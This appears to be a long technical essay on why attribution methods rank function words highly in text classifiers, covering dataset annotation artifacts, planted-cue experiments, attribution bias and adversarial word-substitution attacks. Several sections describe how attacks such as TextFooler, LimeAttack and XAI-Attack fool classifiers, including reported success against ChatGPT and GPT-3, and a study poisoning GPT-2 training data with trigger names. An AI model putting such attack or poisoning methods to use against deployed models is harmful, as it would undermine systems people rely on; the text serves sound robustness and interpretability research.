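| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the expected accuracy of a rule that picks the assumption with "not" when only one has it, and guesses otherwise. On the test examples the rule is barely better than chance, so "not" alone can't explain BERT's 77% accuracy. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other frequent words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and productive ones in "cannot" and "will not". On the examples that were easy for BERT, it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

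The evidence that BERT used some kind of cue is much stronger. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or reason, its best run still reached 71% accuracy. Niven and Kao then balanced the test set by adding a copy of every example with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped. A classifier that ignores the claim gives the same answer to the original and the copy, so it gets exactly one right. On the balanced set, BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

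*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded that nobody could solve the task by looking at words and phrases alone. The 71% shows that a classifier could do surprisingly well that way on the original test. But BERT dates from 2018 and had only 1,210 training examples here, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

Natural language inference has the same problem on a larger scale. For the SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three new ones, one that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. It got 67% right on SNLI and 52% to 54% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. Always choosing the most common label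 would give about 35%.

The workers apparently relied on a few quick methods. To contradict a sentence, they often negated something, so "no", "never" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. For example, one worker added "to help provide for her family" to a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks. "Because" appeared in 4.1% of MultiNLI's neutral sentences. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their neutral example was about puppies running "to catch a stick".

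Negation is partly a legitimate cue for the contradiction label, because adding "not" can create a contradiction. But the association is as strong as it is because of the workers' habits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that the association does not hold in text from more natural conditions. Counterexamples are also scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, in only 1,521 of which the second sentence contained a negation word and still followed from the first.

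Removing the easy examples does not necessarily solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will mostly occur under the other two labels and become a cue for those instead.

### How a tiny skew becomes statistically significant

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to find such words. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of them under a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without any association, then

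$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Take a collection of reviews that is half positive and half negative. "The" occurs in 10,000 of them, 52% of which are positive, and "superb" occurs in 50, of which 90% are positive. Then

$$z_{\text{the}} = \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000}} = 4.0 \qquad z_{\text{superb}} = \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{0.25/50}} \approx 5.7$$

The two values are fairly close, but "superb" reveals far more about a review than "the" does. The log-odds, $\ln(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$, are 0.08 for "the" and 2.2 for "superb", so it would take about 27 independent words like "the" to match one "superb".

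For a given share, the $z$-statistic grows with the square root of $n$. In a million reviews, "the" would reach $z = 4$ again with a share of only 50.2%. A frequent word's skew can therefore be detectable even when it is useless for judging a particular review. Always guessing "positive" when "the" appears would give 200 more correct answers in the 10,000 reviews than random guessing. But once the classifier also reads the other words, "the" can change the decision only when those words put the probability of "positive" between 48% and 50%.

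This limits how much such a skew can change an importance score. If a classifier has learned exactly this association and adds up the evidence from each word, deleting "the" lowers the probability by at most 0.02. The deletion score of 0.06 in the earlier invented example would need another cause, such as the broken sentence left by the deletion or a weight larger than the data justify.

Gardner and colleagues correct for testing 28,000 words in SNLI, which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. "The" would fall below this threshold with 10,000 reviews and exceed it with 16,000. They also count repeated occurrences of a word in the same text separately, which would exaggerate the evidence for function words in long reviews. If the 10,000 occurrences of "the" came from 2,500 reviews with four each, the effective sample would be 2,500 and $z$ would be 2.

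In SNLI, where $p_0$ is one third, "for" and "to" have the highest values for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for "follows". The workers' habits probably explain this. Purpose clauses need "to" or "for", and an easy way to write something that follows from a picture caption is "there are animals outdoors", which was the example in the instructions. These function words have a real association with the labels in the data, but their meaning doesn't make a sentence neutral or true.

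Gardner and colleagues model a writer who discards a share $r$ of the examples that combine a certain word with the less expected of two labels. The word then occurs with the other label in a share $1/(2-r)$ of cases. Discarding less than 8% of these examples is enough to raise that share from 50% to 52%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove this skew and only makes it easier to detect.

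Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up these associations by giving single-word inputs to a classifier trained on SNLI. Words with a high $z$ for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low $z$. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The groups mixed function words with content words, and single-word inputs are very unlike the training data, so the result doesn't show how much "to" matters in a normal sentence.

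### Is every single-word association spurious?

A spurious correlation is, roughly, one that holds in the training data but that a model shouldn't rely on. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every association between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after a negation or in sarcasm, so a reader who understands the language would never decide on that word alone. They therefore want test data in which every word occurs equally often with every label. They accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, but they want to measure whether a machine understands the text.

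Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can be associated with the label without affecting it. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, yet replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive. A word can also affect the label without being associated with it. In the four phrases "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", every word occurs once with each label and so has a $z$ of zero, but swapping "very" with "not" or "good" with "bad" reverses a phrase's label.

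Eisenstein also shows that single words would rarely be balanced across labels. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, where 10% of the positive ones praise something by negating a bad word ("isn't boring") and 40% of the negative ones criticise it by negating a good word ("isn't funny"). Then only 20% of the reviews with "isn't" are positive, as are 69% of those with a good word. Both words are independent of the label only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use negation. It would be unreasonable to call ordinary reviews biased because they don't meet that condition.

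Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but could be changed without altering it. In sentiment analysis, that would include "the" and exclude "not". This definition seems more useful for studying attacks than Gardner and colleagues' version, which puts "the", "not" and "superb" in the same class. But it requires someone to know which words affect the label, and he admits that neither definition separates "isn't" from "funny". The claim that a classifier should learn sentiment from the adjective and not from the negation therefore needs a further argument.

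Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that any single word can mislead a model, but they doubt that balancing the data solves the problem. A model could memorise the four phrases as word pairs, learn that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these phrases, and balancing every combination of words would do the same to any dataset. They add that people need default assumptions because most texts leave a lot unsaid.

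Joshi and colleagues tested remedies on both necessary cues (negation and word overlap) and an irrelevant one (two exclamation marks they had added to the data). Removing the cue from the model's internal representation worked for the exclamation marks but clearly hurt performance when the cue was necessary. This supports treating "not" differently from a word like "the".

### What a model does with a planted cue

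In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied how a model processes such a cue internally. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after placing one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they mentioned the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they mentioned the "positive" one.

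Accuracy still fell by 4 points with a weaker association, when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews (about 25) and 80% of those had the expected label. The $z$-statistic for such a name is only about 3, which would not pass Gardner and colleagues' threshold for SNLI. A rare word can therefore influence a model even if this test doesn't flag it, and the test can also flag common words that aren't useful for predicting the label.

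Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect by copying internal values from a run with a neutral name into a run with the planted name and observing how the output changed. Early layers appear to attach information to the name. A few attention heads near the end of the network, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, then use that information to shift the output towards a label. Switching off those heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and had little effect on reviews with their original actors.

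Eshuijs and colleagues turned this into an importance score that measures how much label information these heads take from each position. The score separated planted names from neutral ones better than integrated gradients did, and about as well as LIME or better, depending on the measure. But they warn that when a model reads a sentence properly, the information about its label may collect at the final full stop, which the score would then rank highest. They studied only actors' names, so we don't know whether GPT-2 handles a skewed "the" or "to" the same way.

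## How can score, model and dataset causes be told apart?

Two kinds of artificial data help to separate the causes of a high importance score. If the labels are random, no word should matter, so a regular preference for "the" must have a cause other than the data. Researchers can also plant a word that decides the label, so they know which word a good score should rank first. Both tests help researchers judge how far to trust a particular score, but neither settles why "the" ranks highly in an ordinary review.

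### Random texts with random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok built data of the first kind for *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025). They generated sequences of 20 random tokens, gave each sequence a random label, and fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 of them. One dataset mixed nouns, determiners and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third used various punctuation marks. They trained each model with ten random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. As expected, the classifiers did no better than guessing on new sequences.

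They then recorded which token each scoring method ranked first in every test sequence, using the same six methods that Kamp and colleagues had compared on DistilBERT. These top tokens give two distributions per method, one over types of token and one over the 20 positions. Both should be even if the method has no preference. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

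$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $KL(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average of $\log(P/M)$, weighted by $P$. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok use it to measure bias in three ways. Aggregate bias is the distance between a method's choices over all ten runs and an even distribution. Consistency is the distance between the separate runs, so a low value means the runs agree. Attribution bias is a method's average distance from the other five methods.

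These measures all show how strongly a method prefers one kind of token, but not whether it favours determiners such as "the". If a method ranks a determiner first in 60% of sequences, a noun first in 20% and a full stop first in 20%, its distance from an even distribution is 0.19 (with natural logarithms). The distance is the same if the determiner and noun percentages are swapped.

The aggregate bias on the data with nouns, determiners and full stops was:

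| Method | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, slope only | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
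| Average | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six model-dataset combinations. Its bias score reached 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas. A method that always ranked the same position first would score 0.77 with natural logarithms or 0.92 with base 2, so the plain gradient's choices were concentrated on a few positions.

In ordinary text, position bias can look like a preference for certain words. On BERT, the methods tended to favour the end of the input, which would raise the score of the final full stop. A bias towards the beginning would raise the score of "the" in every review that opens with it.

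### Does the bias come from the method?

Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that the bias should come from the scoring method rather than the underlying model. They point out that the method furthest from the others was also furthest from an even distribution in all six combinations for position and in four of six for token type. But this match is partly arithmetic, because if five methods choose evenly and a sixth does not, the sixth will be far from both the even distribution and the other five.

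The table also shows the plain gradient's token-type bias rising from 0.04 to 0.30 with a change of model. To see how much depends on each factor, one can take the twelve values for each dataset (six methods on two models) and split their variation into a part for the method, a part for the model and a remainder for particular combinations of the two:

| Bias | Dataset | Method | Model | Combination |
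|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token type | Nouns, determiners, full stops | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Token type | Full stops, commas | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| Token type | Various punctuation | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Position | Nouns, determiners, full stops | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Position | Full stops, commas | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Position | Various punctuation | 9% | 81% | 10% |

These shares are rough, especially in the second row, because they are based on two models and rounded values. Still, the method dominates in only three or four of the six cases. The first row is the only one about function words rather than punctuation, and there the method accounts for about a third of the variation.

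The seed also matters. For token type, the distance between runs averaged 0.19 on BERT and 0.23 on ModernBERT, while the aggregate bias, averaged over the three datasets, was only 0.09 and 0.17. Separate runs therefore seem to have had different biases that partly cancelled out when Kamp, Bakker and Blok combined them. They also simulated methods that choose at random, and in every case the real runs differed by more than chance could explain. The method was the same in all ten runs, so most of these differences must come from the trained weights.

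It would also be wrong to treat every preference as an error, because a classifier trained on random labels can respond to its input and still be right only half the time. Its pretraining, or a coincidence in the labels, might make its output rise slightly whenever a text begins with a determiner. A score that ranked the determiner first would then be faithful. Random labels rule out a useful association in the data, but they don't guarantee that the network ignores the word.

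A scoring method and a trained model seem to produce the bias together. This is also closer to the explanation in Kamp's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (September 2026), which traces the disagreement between methods to systematic deviations in both models and methods.

### When the label depends on something missing

Kamp, Bakker and Blok also trained both models on a task with a real answer, which was to decide whether a text contains causal claims. They took sentences about climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion and joined them in threes, so that each text had either three causal sentences or none. Every group of three appeared in all six possible orders. This made 5,400 training texts from 900 groups and 600 test texts from 100. Both models reached an F1 above 0.98. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that takes account of both missed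 cases and false alarms.)

On BERT, LIME mostly ranked causal verbs such as "increases" and "triggered" first. On ModernBERT, the slope-only version of integrated gradients made a more mixed selection, including causal verbs, determiners, punctuation and topic words such as "climate" and "regime". The methods chose function words and punctuation more often in the texts without causal claims.

That difference arises because a causal text contains words that justify its label, while a text without causal claims gets its label for lacking them. An importance score can rank only the words that are present. If they all matter about equally little, small differences decide the ranking, and function words can reach the top simply because they are common. Kamp, Bakker and Blok don't give counts, so it is unclear whether function words reached the top more often than their base rate would predict,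 even in texts without causal claims.

The data may also contain a cue that no single word expresses, such as length. The causal sentences averaged 24.6 words and the others 18.4, so texts of three sentences would differ by about 19 words on average. A classifier could use length to help separate the labels, and in the word scores that effect would be divided among words that have nothing to do with causation.

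Using all six orders makes position bias measurable. Every sentence appears equally often at the beginning, middle and end, so an unbiased method should find the most important sentence equally often in each place. BERT's scores leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in the texts without causal claims. For those texts, ModernBERT's scores were almost even, with an aggregate bias of 0.01 to 0.03. Once the model had learned the task, the scores therefore depended mostly on the sentences rather than their positions.

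### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

It would be convenient to have a number that shows whether a ranking is faithful. Two common candidates come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $R_i$ be the words that an explanation selects from text $X_i$. For $n$ texts,

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(F_y(X_i) - F_y(R_i)\big)$$

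$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(F_y(X_i) - F_y(X_i \setminus R_i)\big)$$

Sufficiency measures how far the label's probability falls when only the selected words remain. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are removed. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also explains. Kamp, Bakker and Blok use these formulas, but their prose swaps the descriptions of the two procedures.

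Suppose a classifier gives "the film is not good" a probability of 0.90 for "negative", and an explanation selects "not good". If the classifier gives 0.88 for "not good" alone and 0.50 for "the film is", sufficiency is 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.40, so the explanation scores well on both.

If an explanation selects one word, comprehensiveness is the average deletion score of the top-ranked word. It then has the same weakness as the deletion score: some of the fall in the classifier's confidence may come from breaking the sentence. Sufficiency has a similar problem because the classifier receives only a fragment, such as "did". Neither measure is an independent check on a score that is also computed by removing words.

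Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not help on the random labels. Kamp, Bakker and Blok calculated both measures for the punctuation data, where the plain gradient had the strongest preference for particular tokens on both models. Both values were close to zero for the plain gradient and for the other methods, so the measures could not distinguish it from them. A sufficiency of zero would normally indicate a faithful explanation, but here it only means that the classifier's probability hardly changed whatever the input was.

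They suggest using the measures to check the model instead, since values near zero show that it has found nothing in the data to exploit. This seems sensible. More generally, a fair comparison should report the size of the scores as well as their order, because some word always ranks first, even when the highest score is 0.001. We can learn little about the classifier from an excess of "the" among scores that small.

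The measures are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added an algorithm designed to raise scores on them. On the Evidence Inference dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, while F1 stayed at 58.2%. LIME without the algorithm scored 0.16. A high value can therefore come from how the system responds to incomplete texts, even if the explanation is random.

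### When the right answer is known

Planted words avoid this problem because the tester knows which words the classifier relies on before calculating any score. In the experiments described earlier, Bastings and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 20%, adding texts whose labels depended only on invented tokens, and confirmed that the classifier trained on this data relied on those tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the classifier had still learned its original task.

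The classifier might treat any text with an invented token as a special case. To reduce this risk, in the versions with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted a single token into ordinary texts without changing the label. They ran another test in which the planted rule always contradicted the text's original label, and the results were very similar.

Their results for a single token and an ordered pair on film sentences appeared earlier. A third version is closer to how function words often work. A token indicated the label only if another special token was also somewhere in the text, just as "not" reverses a judgement only when there is a judgement to reverse. The table shows the share of the top two places that these tokens took, on the film sentences of SST, on longer film reviews (IMDB) and on Wikipedia comments that people had marked as toxic or not:

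| Score | BERT, SST | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Wikipedia | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm is again the best choice for BERT, but on the LSTM it fills only about half of the places correctly. In the test with a single planted token, gradient times input found the token every time on the LSTM, but it does much worse here. A test with one easy token can therefore make a method look better than it is, and a result for one kind of network doesn't carry over to another.

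Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking they had to go to find all the planted tokens. For gradient times input on BERT, the single token planted in an IMDB review ranked first in 59% of reviews, but its average rank across all reviews was 106. Its average rank in the other 41% must therefore have been about 257. On the LSTM, a random ranking placed the token at rank 120 on average, which implies reviews of about 240 tokens. BERT's reviews may be somewhat longer because it splits rare words.

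When the score missed the decisive token, it seems to have ranked that token near the bottom, probably because the token's score was large but had the wrong sign. "The", with a score near zero, could then outrank it. Ranking by absolute value might correct this, but it would also mix words that support the label with words that count against it.

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in the random-label tests but does best on BERT in the planted tests. These results are compatible because a small preference for certain positions can decide the ranking when no word matters, but may have no effect when one word matters a great deal. Ordinary texts lie somewhere in between. The bias is probably most harmful where the evidence is weak or missing, as in the texts without causal claims.

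An invented token that always determines the label also differs from "the", which at best shifts the odds slightly. Bastings and colleagues mention that an existing word would work too if the data contain no counterexamples, for instance if "not" appears only in negative texts. A tester could plant a function word in this way and check whether the score ranks it highly. Planting a decisive content word and counting how often "the" outranks it would be just as useful, because it would directly measure how often function words are ranked highly by mistake.

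### Testing a high score step by step

When "the" often ranks near the top for a real classifier, six tests can narrow down the cause. Tests 3 and 6 take the most compute because they require retraining the classifier.

1. Compare the share of function words among the top-ranked words with their base rate in the texts. If the two are about equal, there is no general excess to explain, although a particular word may still stand out. If the excess disappears in a comparison with equally predictable content words, predictability explains it better than word class does.

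2. Keep the classifier and change the scoring method. If the excess disappears under a method that did well in a planted test on the same kind of network, it was probably a score artefact. If it remains, the classifier may depend on the words. Agreement between deletion, LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three remove words and may share an error.

3. Keep the method and the data, and retrain with other seeds. If "the" ranks highly in three runs out of ten, the data alone can't explain it. The cause lies in the weights of those runs, or in how the score responds to them. If it ranks highly in all ten, the data, the pretraining, the design of the network and the scoring method all remain possible.

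4. Resample the word instead of deleting it, leaving the original word out of the average. If the probability drops when "the" is missing but not when "this" or "a" takes its place, the deletion score mostly reflected the gap. If natural replacements also lower it, the classifier does respond to which word is there.

5. Check whether the word is associated with the label in the training data, using both the $z$-statistic and the size of the skew. Without an association, the dependence looks like a model artefact. With one, a dataset regularity is the likely source, provided the skew is large enough to explain the effect.

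6. Balance the data so that the word occurs equally often with each label, then retrain with several seeds. If the dependence disappears, the association caused it. A fair comparison also needs classifiers trained after removing the same number of random examples, since a smaller training set can change the result by itself.

The third step is easy to neglect. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT with ten seeds but analysed only the run whose scores varied least, so their figures of 14% to 40% stop words come from one set of weights. Extra runs can be quick on small models. Kamp, Bakker and Blok fine-tuned BERT for the causal task in six minutes on a single graphics card, so ten runs would take about an hour. Retraining a large language model ten times would take far more computation.

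The results can still point to more than one cause. Suppose 52% of the occurrences of "the" are in positive reviews, which justifies an effect of at most 0.02 on the probability. In all ten runs, replacing "the" with "this" lowers the probability by 0.05, but only by 0.02 after the data is balanced. The association accounts for the other 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 it justifies, so the model has exaggerated a real regularity. The 0.02 that remains after balancing may come from pretraining or from word pairs such as "the film", which can still predict the label when only "the" is balanced.

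Balancing the data may also fail to change the model's behaviour. Researchers who fine-tuned models on rebalanced data found that the models still had biases matching those of the original data. So if "the" keeps its high score after the sixth step, a dataset regularity could still be the cause, particularly one that involves several words.

The steps also require different kinds of access. The classifier's developer can carry out all six. An attacker who can only send texts and read the probabilities can compare base rates, try several removal methods and resample words. These checks can show that a score mostly reflects broken sentences, but the attacker can't tell a model artefact from a dataset regularity without the training data.

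## Why do most attacks skip stop words, and what does that hide?

Most attacks remove stop words such as "the" and "not" from the ranking, even when they are at the top, and move on to the next content word. This helps keep the altered texts readable, but it also means the success rates measure attacks on only part of the vocabulary.

### The filter in TextFooler

TextFooler, the standard case, ranks words by deletion score, and when a deletion changes the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability. With two labels, this widens the gaps between scores but doesn't change their order, because the words that change the label already cause the largest drops in the original label's probability. With more labels, the order can change. Suppose a news classifier gives "sports" 0.40 and three other topics 0.20 each. Deleting one word lowers "sports" to 0.28, which is still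 the highest probability, so the word scores 0.12. Deleting another lowers "sports" only to 0.30 but raises "world" to 0.35, so that word scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and ranks higher.

After ranking the words, TextFooler drops any that are on the NLTK or spaCy stop word lists. Jin and colleagues give "the", "when" and "none" as examples and say they drop these words "to avoid grammar destruction".

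In the earlier two-word review "not dull", deleting "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.10 and changes the label, so "not" scores 1.40. "Dull" scores 0.80. Although "not" ranks first, TextFooler discards it and looks for a synonym of "dull".

The attack works well even though it can't change these words. It cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on one-sentence film reviews, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on full-length IMDB reviews, where it changed 6.1% of the words. But the two lists cover a large part of any text. In the burrito review discussed earlier, 26 of the 54 distinct words are on spaCy's list, so TextFooler could change at most 28.

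### Before or after the scoring

Later attacks differ in when they filter. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) scores each word by replacing it with a placeholder, then filters out stop words to make the altered texts more readable and fluent. Its pseudocode omits this step, so a programmer who followed only the pseudocode would attack stop words too. LimeAttack filters out stop words before scoring. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) defines its importance score only for content words.

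| Attack | List | When it filters | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | NLTK and spaCy | After scoring | Grammar |
| BeamAttack | NLTK | After scoring | Readability and fluency |
| LimeAttack | NLTK | Before scoring | None |

With deletion scores, filtering stop words before rather than after scoring changes only the number of queries. Each score depends on one deletion, so the content words keep the same order either way. In a 20-word review with nine stop words, scoring every word takes 21 queries, including one for the full text, while filtering first takes 12. That would save about 5% of the 166 queries TextFooler used on an average film review. BeamAttack used 650 because it keeps ten altered texts at once, so the saving would be little more than 1%.

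The saving matters more to LimeAttack, which has a budget of 100 queries and makes as many masked variants as the text has words. The texts in one of its datasets, questions and answers from Yahoo, average 151 words, so the variants alone would exceed the budget. If stop words make up 45% of such a text and LimeAttack counts only the remaining words, the ranking takes about 83 queries and leaves 17 for the search.

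Filtering stop words first also reduces the number of unknowns in the linear model, which has one coefficient per word and a constant. For a 20-word review, the full model has 21 unknowns but only 20 variants to estimate them from. Removing the nine stop words leaves 12 unknowns. Twenty variants would then be enough in principle, but 11 variants, one per remaining word, would still be one too few. Zhu and colleagues say only that the number of variants is consistent with the number of tokens, which could mean 20 or 11.

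Filtering out stop words first can also change the scores of the content words. In the "not dull" example, now with probabilities instead of labels, suppose the classifier gives 0.80 to the whole phrase, 0.40 to "not" alone, 0.10 to "dull" alone and 0.50 to an empty text. An unweighted linear fit to all four variants gives "not" a coefficient of 0.30 and "dull" a coefficient of zero. If the program filters first and never masks "not", the fit uses only "not dull" and "not", and "dull" gets 0.40. This second score measures the effect of "dull" when "not" is present. That suits an attacker who doesn't intend to change "not", but it is a different explanation of the same prediction.

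### The default in TextAttack

Many researchers run these attacks through TextAttack, a Python library with ready-made versions of published attacks. By default, its stop word constraint prevents attacks from swapping any word on NLTK's list, but users can supply a different list. The library's version of TextFooler uses the stop words from the attack's original public code instead.

TextAttack describes constraints like the stop-word filter as excluding parts of the search space, and its ranking code scores only the word positions it receives. TextFooler therefore seems to filter stop words before scoring in TextAttack but after scoring in the original paper. The *BeamAttack* experiments ran TextFooler through TextAttack and counted 113.8 queries per film review, compared with 123 to 166 in the original paper, depending on the classifier. Skipping about nine stop words per review would explain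 part of the difference.

The constraint is also case-sensitive. NLTK's list is in lower case, and the published code does not convert the text to match, so an attack can change "Not" at the beginning of "Not a bad film" but cannot change "not" in the middle of a sentence. This makes no difference in datasets that are already in lower case. In others, a study that reports using TextAttack's filter may still include attacks on a few stop words at the start of sentences.

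### How good are the reasons?

Attacks skip stop words partly because function words have few synonyms that could replace them. "Of", for example, has almost none. WordNet, a dictionary database that several attacks use, covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Yet some function words have close equivalents, such as "on" and "upon" or "although" and "though". "This film" can also often replace "the film" without losing meaning for the reader.

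Skipping stop words does protect grammar in many cases. Replacing "is" with "are" breaks a sentence, and so does replacing "of" with most other prepositions. But TextFooler already requires replacements to have the same part of speech and rejects sentences that differ too much from the original. Those checks might stop some of the bad replacements without a stop-word filter, so it is unclear how much the filter adds.

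Skipping stop words doesn't guarantee good grammar. Jin and colleagues list grammatical errors as a frequent problem and give the example "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where the original had "biking". People rated the grammar of the altered film reviews at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. In an example from the *BeamAttack* comparison, TextFooler left every function word intact but turned part of a review into "leeds an enormous foreboding of empathy for its specs".

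The best reason to skip stop words is that they include negations such as "not", and a classifier should usually change its answer when "not" is replaced. However, stop-word lists differ in which negations they include. LimeAttack and BeamAttack use NLTK's list, which lacks "never", "nothing" and "without", while TextFooler's combined list includes all three. Neither list includes verbs such as "fails" and "lacks", which can reverse a judgement just as well.

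This last reason doesn't apply to "the" or "this". Fixed lists treat words like these the same as negations, but a filter for sentiment attacks could protect negations and still let the attack change "the" and "this".

Some attacks don't need replacement words. TextBugger, from 2018, can delete, insert or swap letters instead, and a reader would barely notice "the" changed to "teh". TextAttack's version of TextBugger still includes the stop word constraint, as does its version of PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. So does a genetic attack that searches by recombining altered texts. People seem to apply the constraint to any attack on words out of habit, whatever the original reason for it was.

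### What the success rates leave out

A success rate obtained with the stop-word filter on doesn't measure a classifier's weakness to changes in function words. If a classifier changed its label whenever "the" became "this", TextFooler would never detect it. Samadi and Sullivan deleted only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so their results have a similar gap.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a comparison of the same attack with and without the stop-word filter, although the experiment is an obvious one and in TextAttack would take little more than removing the constraint. Jin and colleagues tested their attack without the ranking and without the similarity check, but not without the filter. The *BeamAttack* experiments vary the size of the search and the source of synonyms, and the main LimeAttack experiments vary the ranking and the way the search selects altered texts.

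Letting TextFooler change stop words could help or hurt the attack. An exhaustive search could not do worse with more words to change, but TextFooler changes words greedily in ranked order, and each change makes the sentence less similar to the original. It might change high-ranking function words that barely affect the prediction, then fail the similarity check on a content word that would have changed the label. The outcome would depend on whether the function words' high scores were artefacts of the scoring method.

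TextFooler scores every stop word before discarding it, so Jin and colleagues must have had deletion scores for all the stop words in 1,000 texts from most of their datasets, but their paper reports no figures for them. The average rank of these words, or the number of attacks in which one ranked first, would have shown how much the filter changed which words were attacked.

The stop-word filter also makes one of TextFooler's comparisons hard to interpret. When TextFooler changed randomly chosen words instead of top-ranked ones, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was still 68.3%. If the random choice ignored the filter, nearly half the chosen words may have been stop words with few usable synonyms, which would make the importance ranking look more valuable than it is. TextAttack's random option avoids this problem because it shuffles only the positions that the constraints allow the attack to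 change.

LimeAttack has less room to work around the filter than the other attacks because it counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words. In an 18-word film review, that allows one change, and the filter rules out almost half of the words. Zhu and colleagues report a success rate of 25% against ChatGPT and 61% against GPT-3 on 100 film reviews, with a limit of 100 queries. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but even in a new test, a low success rate would show only that the model withstands single changes to content words. Changing a function word could still fool it.

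Defences trained on these attacks have the same gap. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's altered texts added to the training data, which raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews. None of those texts contained a changed stop word. The retrained classifier may handle function words better as a side effect, but the test could not show this because the second attack also skipped stop words.

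### Inserting the words that cause errors

An attack that inserts words has less reason to filter out stop words, because it needs no synonyms and one extra word leaves the rest of the sentence intact. *XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) inserts words and describes no stop word filter.

The attack starts with texts that the classifier mislabels. LIME or SHAP identifies the word in each text that contributed most to the wrong label. The attack then puts this word at the beginning of texts that the classifier labels correctly, and every text whose predicted label changes becomes an adversarial example. The attacker needs only the predicted labels and a set of labelled texts that the classifier was not trained on. The altered texts don't have to look natural, because the aim is to find words that the classifier handles incorrectly.

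In their example, "like" was a sign of positive sentiment. The verb often does express positive sentiment, but the preposition in "it feels like a long advertisement" does not. The classifier has presumably carried the association over from the verb to the preposition. A stop word list that matches words only by spelling cannot distinguish the two uses either.

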